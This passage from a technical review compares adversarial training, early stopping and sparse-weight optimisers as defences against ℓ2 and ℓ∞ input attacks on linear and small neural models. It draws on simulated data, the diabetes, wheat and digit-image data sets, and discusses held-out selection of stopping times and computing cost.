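| Ordinary training, after one step | 41% | about 100% |
| Adversarial training, at the start with very small steps | 2% | 3% |

On this task, adversarial training is a much better defence than early stopping, and it is also far more accurate on unchanged inputs. Much of the advantage on unchanged inputs arises because the true model is sparse and soft-thresholding removes most of the irrelevant features. A Lasso penalty on unchanged data could do the same.

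When Donhauser and colleagues train on Euclidean attacks of radius 0.5, however, the risks remain large with or without a ridge penalty. They expect this, because training on Euclidean attacks penalises the same norm as ridge and so does little more than rescale the classifier. The risks are large in this experiment because there is too little data. With eight features per data point, the classifier after one ordinary training step already errs on 41% of unchanged inputs and, by the same kind of calculation, on about 61% under a consistent Euclidean attack of radius 0.5.

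### Gradient descent against algorithms that favour sparse weights

Tsilivis and colleagues test whether the choice of training algorithm matters under ℓ∞ attacks. Their simulated data have 512 features and between 64 and 1,024 training points, and a linear rule determines the labels. They compare three methods:

- gradient descent on the weights
- coordinate descent
- gradient descent on a diagonal linear network, which is still linear in the input

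For each data set, they first estimate r_max, the largest radius at which the attacked training points remain separable. They then train all three methods on attacks at fixed fractions of r_max and test them at the same radius. They measure the generalisation gap, which is accuracy on the training data minus accuracy on new data.

When both the true weights and the inputs are dense, gradient descent, coordinate descent and the diagonal network generalise about equally well without attacks. With attacks and few training points, the generalisation gap for gradient descent is more than 20 percentage points larger than for the other two. When only four true weights are expected to be nonzero, coordinate descent and the diagonal network do better even without attacks, and attacks increase their advantage. With dense true weights and sparse inputs, coordinate descent has no such advantage.

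The first result is stronger than the theory predicts. Upper bounds on the error suggest that ℓ1 and ℓ2 methods should perform similarly on dense data under strong attacks, but Tsilivis and colleagues acknowledge that these bounds were too loose for the sparse (ℓ1) methods.

Two features of the design limit what the experiment shows. All methods stop when the training loss reaches 0.001 or after 200,000 iterations, whichever comes first. This makes the comparison fair near the end of training, but gradient descent might have done better if stopped earlier. Adding training points can lower r_max but never raise it, so the larger data sets generally come with weaker attacks. The curves against sample size therefore combine the effect of more data with that of a smaller radius.

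The ranking of the algorithms can also depend on whether one measures accuracy on unchanged or attacked inputs. On dense data, with training at half of r_max, gradient descent generalises better on unchanged inputs but worse under attack. Selecting the algorithm by accuracy on unchanged held-out data would therefore favour the less robust one.

### A two-stage estimator with limited data

Scetbon and Dohmatob test their two-stage estimator, which first estimates the true weights and the covariance and then shrinks the weights to defend against a known attack. They simulate regression under ℓ∞ attacks with 200 uncorrelated features, ten of which have nonzero true weights. The feature variances are draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The adversarial risk falls as the sample grows, whether the second stage uses the general primal-dual algorithm or soft-thresholding.

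This is a useful test of the second stage because the variances are unequal. With 200 such draws, the smallest variance is typically around 0.005. The estimated weight of a feature with that variance must be 200 times as large as that of a feature with variance 1 to remain nonzero after soft-thresholding.

Scetbon and Dohmatob compare their estimator with the one by Xing and colleagues under Euclidean attacks, at several sample sizes and radii, and find similar standard and adversarial risks. This suggests that the more general method performs nearly as well as the older one in the case the older one was designed for.

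These simulations show that the estimator works with finite samples, but not that it beats adversarial training or early stopping. The plots of gradient descent cannot provide that comparison because they use the exact path for unlimited data and so contain no sampling error.

### Diabetes and wheat data

Ribeiro and colleagues compare the regularisation paths of adversarial training with those of ridge and the Lasso on the diabetes data. The data contain ten variables for each of 442 patients: age, sex, body mass index, blood pressure and six blood serum measurements. The response is a measure of disease progression.

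The paths match closely in their coefficients, but this comparison does not measure errors under attack. The data set would also be a weak test of overfitting, because it has 44 patients per variable. Fitting label noise by least squares adds only about 10/442, or 2%, of the noise variance to the prediction error at the training inputs. Early stopping could still protect the model by shrinking its weights, but there would be little fitted noise to remove.

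The wheat data have many more features than samples. Ribeiro and colleagues predict a plant trait from genetic markers and choose the penalty or training radius by grid search. With 1,000 markers, the tuned Lasso and ℓ∞ adversarial training have clearly lower test errors than the minimum-ℓ1-norm interpolator. As the number of markers grows, the three methods become about equally accurate.

With enough markers, interpolation thus does not appear to worsen test error on unchanged inputs. However, a model can predict such inputs well and still be vulnerable to attack. The result shows that adversarial training works as an ordinary regulariser on real data, which is a different use from defending against an attacker.

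Ribeiro and colleagues also measure errors under attack in their simulated and real examples, and find that the best training radius is not always the attack radius used at test time. The training radius is therefore worth tuning even when the attack radius is known. A defender who sets the two equal may be comparing an untuned method with a tuned one.

None of these data sets involves spam or malware, where an attacker might add or remove a few words or program components. If the attacker can change at most k yes/no features, the score can shift by roughly the sum of the k largest absolute weights, so spreading the weights evenly is a defence. For example, a model with a single weight of 1 and a model with 100 weights of 0.1 have the same ℓ2 norm, but changing five features can shift the first model's score by 1 and the second's by 0.5. Under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.1, the first model's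 score can shift by 0.1 and the second's by 1. Results for ℓ∞ attacks therefore should not guide the choice of a filter against word insertions.

### Experiments with models that are not linear in the input

Some experiments in the same papers use nonlinear models and need separate treatment. Ribeiro and colleagues apply random Fourier features to the diabetes data. The resulting model is linear in the transformed features, but attacking those features differs from attacking the patient's measurements.

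Donhauser and colleagues use ordinary training to fit networks with one hidden layer to 2,000 images of the digits 1 and 3. To reduce label noise, they first remove every image that took any of three networks more than 100 passes through the data to fit. Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack is still noticeably higher at the best stopping time than at the end of training. This is direct evidence that stopping ordinary training early can help a nonlinear classifier. But they choose the best stopping time from the test results, which exaggerates the gain. They also approximate the attacks with ten gradient steps, so the true accuracies may be lower.

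Tsilivis and colleagues train a similar network on 100 images of the digits 2 and 7, with ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.2. They compare gradient descent with sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount at each step. Sign descent's test accuracy under attack is 4.11 percentage points higher on average over three runs. Test error rises late in training with gradient descent but not with sign descent. With convolutional networks, gradient descent does better. The best algorithm for an attack on a linear model is therefore not necessarily the best for the same attack on a network.

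### Choosing the stopping time on held-out data

A defender who selects the stopping time on held-out data must measure the error under the expected attack, because error on unchanged inputs can be misleading.

The standard and adversarial risks can have very different optimal stopping times. In the earlier example with 10,000 features, variances of 1/k² and unlimited data, the standard risk falls throughout training, so choosing the stopping time by validation on unchanged inputs would mean never stopping. That would give an adversarial risk of 1.0, compared with about 0.029 from stopping at t = 6,000.

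The other problem arises even when the best stopping times nearly coincide, because the error on unchanged inputs can be almost flat after its minimum. The values below are for the earlier example of harmful overfitting, with 1,000 training points and a million weak features. They are approximate and come from the Gaussian risk formula.

| Stopping time t | Held-out error, unchanged inputs | Held-out error under attack | Adversarial risk against the noise-free answer |
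|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.255 | 0.34 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 0.253 | 0.34 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.253 | 0.43 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 0.253 | 2.07 | 1.09 |
| Never stop | 0.253 | 4.03 | 2.6 |

The standard risk is lowest near t = 6 and the noise-free adversarial risk near t = 5. But training to convergence raises the error on unchanged inputs by only about 0.00025. To detect this difference at two standard errors, a defender would need roughly 16,000 held-out points, 16 times the size of the training set. With fewer points, the defender would be choosing almost at random between stopping at t = 6 and training to convergence, although the adversarial risk differs by a factor of more than 100. The held-out error under attack rises twelvefold over the same range, which the defender could detect even with a small held-out set.

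Noisy held-out labels introduce a smaller bias than validation on unchanged inputs can. With noisy labels, the expected held-out error under attack is lowest near t = 3.1. Stopping there gives a noise-free adversarial risk of about 0.0235, about 15% above the minimum.

For linear models, the adversarial loss has a closed form, so the adversarial error on held-out data is quick to compute. The same held-out scores work for every attack radius, so one training run gives the best stopping time for each radius with almost no extra computation. The defender should save models throughout training, since the risk can have more than one local minimum, and should report the final error on data not used to choose the stopping time.

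A fair experiment would use the same held-out points and the same attack to select the training radius, any additional penalty and the stopping time of adversarial training.

### Computing cost

For a linear model, a gradient step takes almost the same amount of computation with or without adversarial training. With 1,000 points and 8,000 features, computing the predictions and the gradient takes about 16 million multiplications, and the attack term adds only a pass over the 8,000 weights. A run of 500,000 steps, as in the simulation by Donhauser and colleagues, takes about 8 trillion multiplications in either case.

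Adversarial training takes much more computation for neural networks because attacks on them have no closed form. Tsilivis and colleagues construct each attack with ten gradient steps, so every update needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

For linear models, early stopping takes less computation to tune than adversarial training. One run of gradient descent produces a model for every stopping time, while adversarial training requires a new solution for every perturbation radius. Starting from the solution for the previous radius reduces the computation. In cross-validation, both methods must repeat the work for every split of the data.

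For squared loss, an eigendecomposition of the 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of inner products between training points gives the gradient-flow weights at any time, without gradient steps. Building and decomposing this matrix takes on the order of 20 billion operations. For Euclidean attacks, adversarial training by repeated ridge regression can reuse the matrix. At 20 radii with 30 rounds each, it needs roughly ten times as many operations as early stopping. For ℓ∞ attacks, the penalties on the features change in every round, so the solver must rebuild the matrix each time, and the total rises to about 5 trillion operations. These figures are estimates for one problem size, not measured running times.

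Tsilivis and colleagues found coordinate descent difficult to run on the adversarial loss at large radii, and it scales poorly to large models because each step updates a single weight. On linear models of this size, however, none of the methods needs so much computation that this alone should decide between them.
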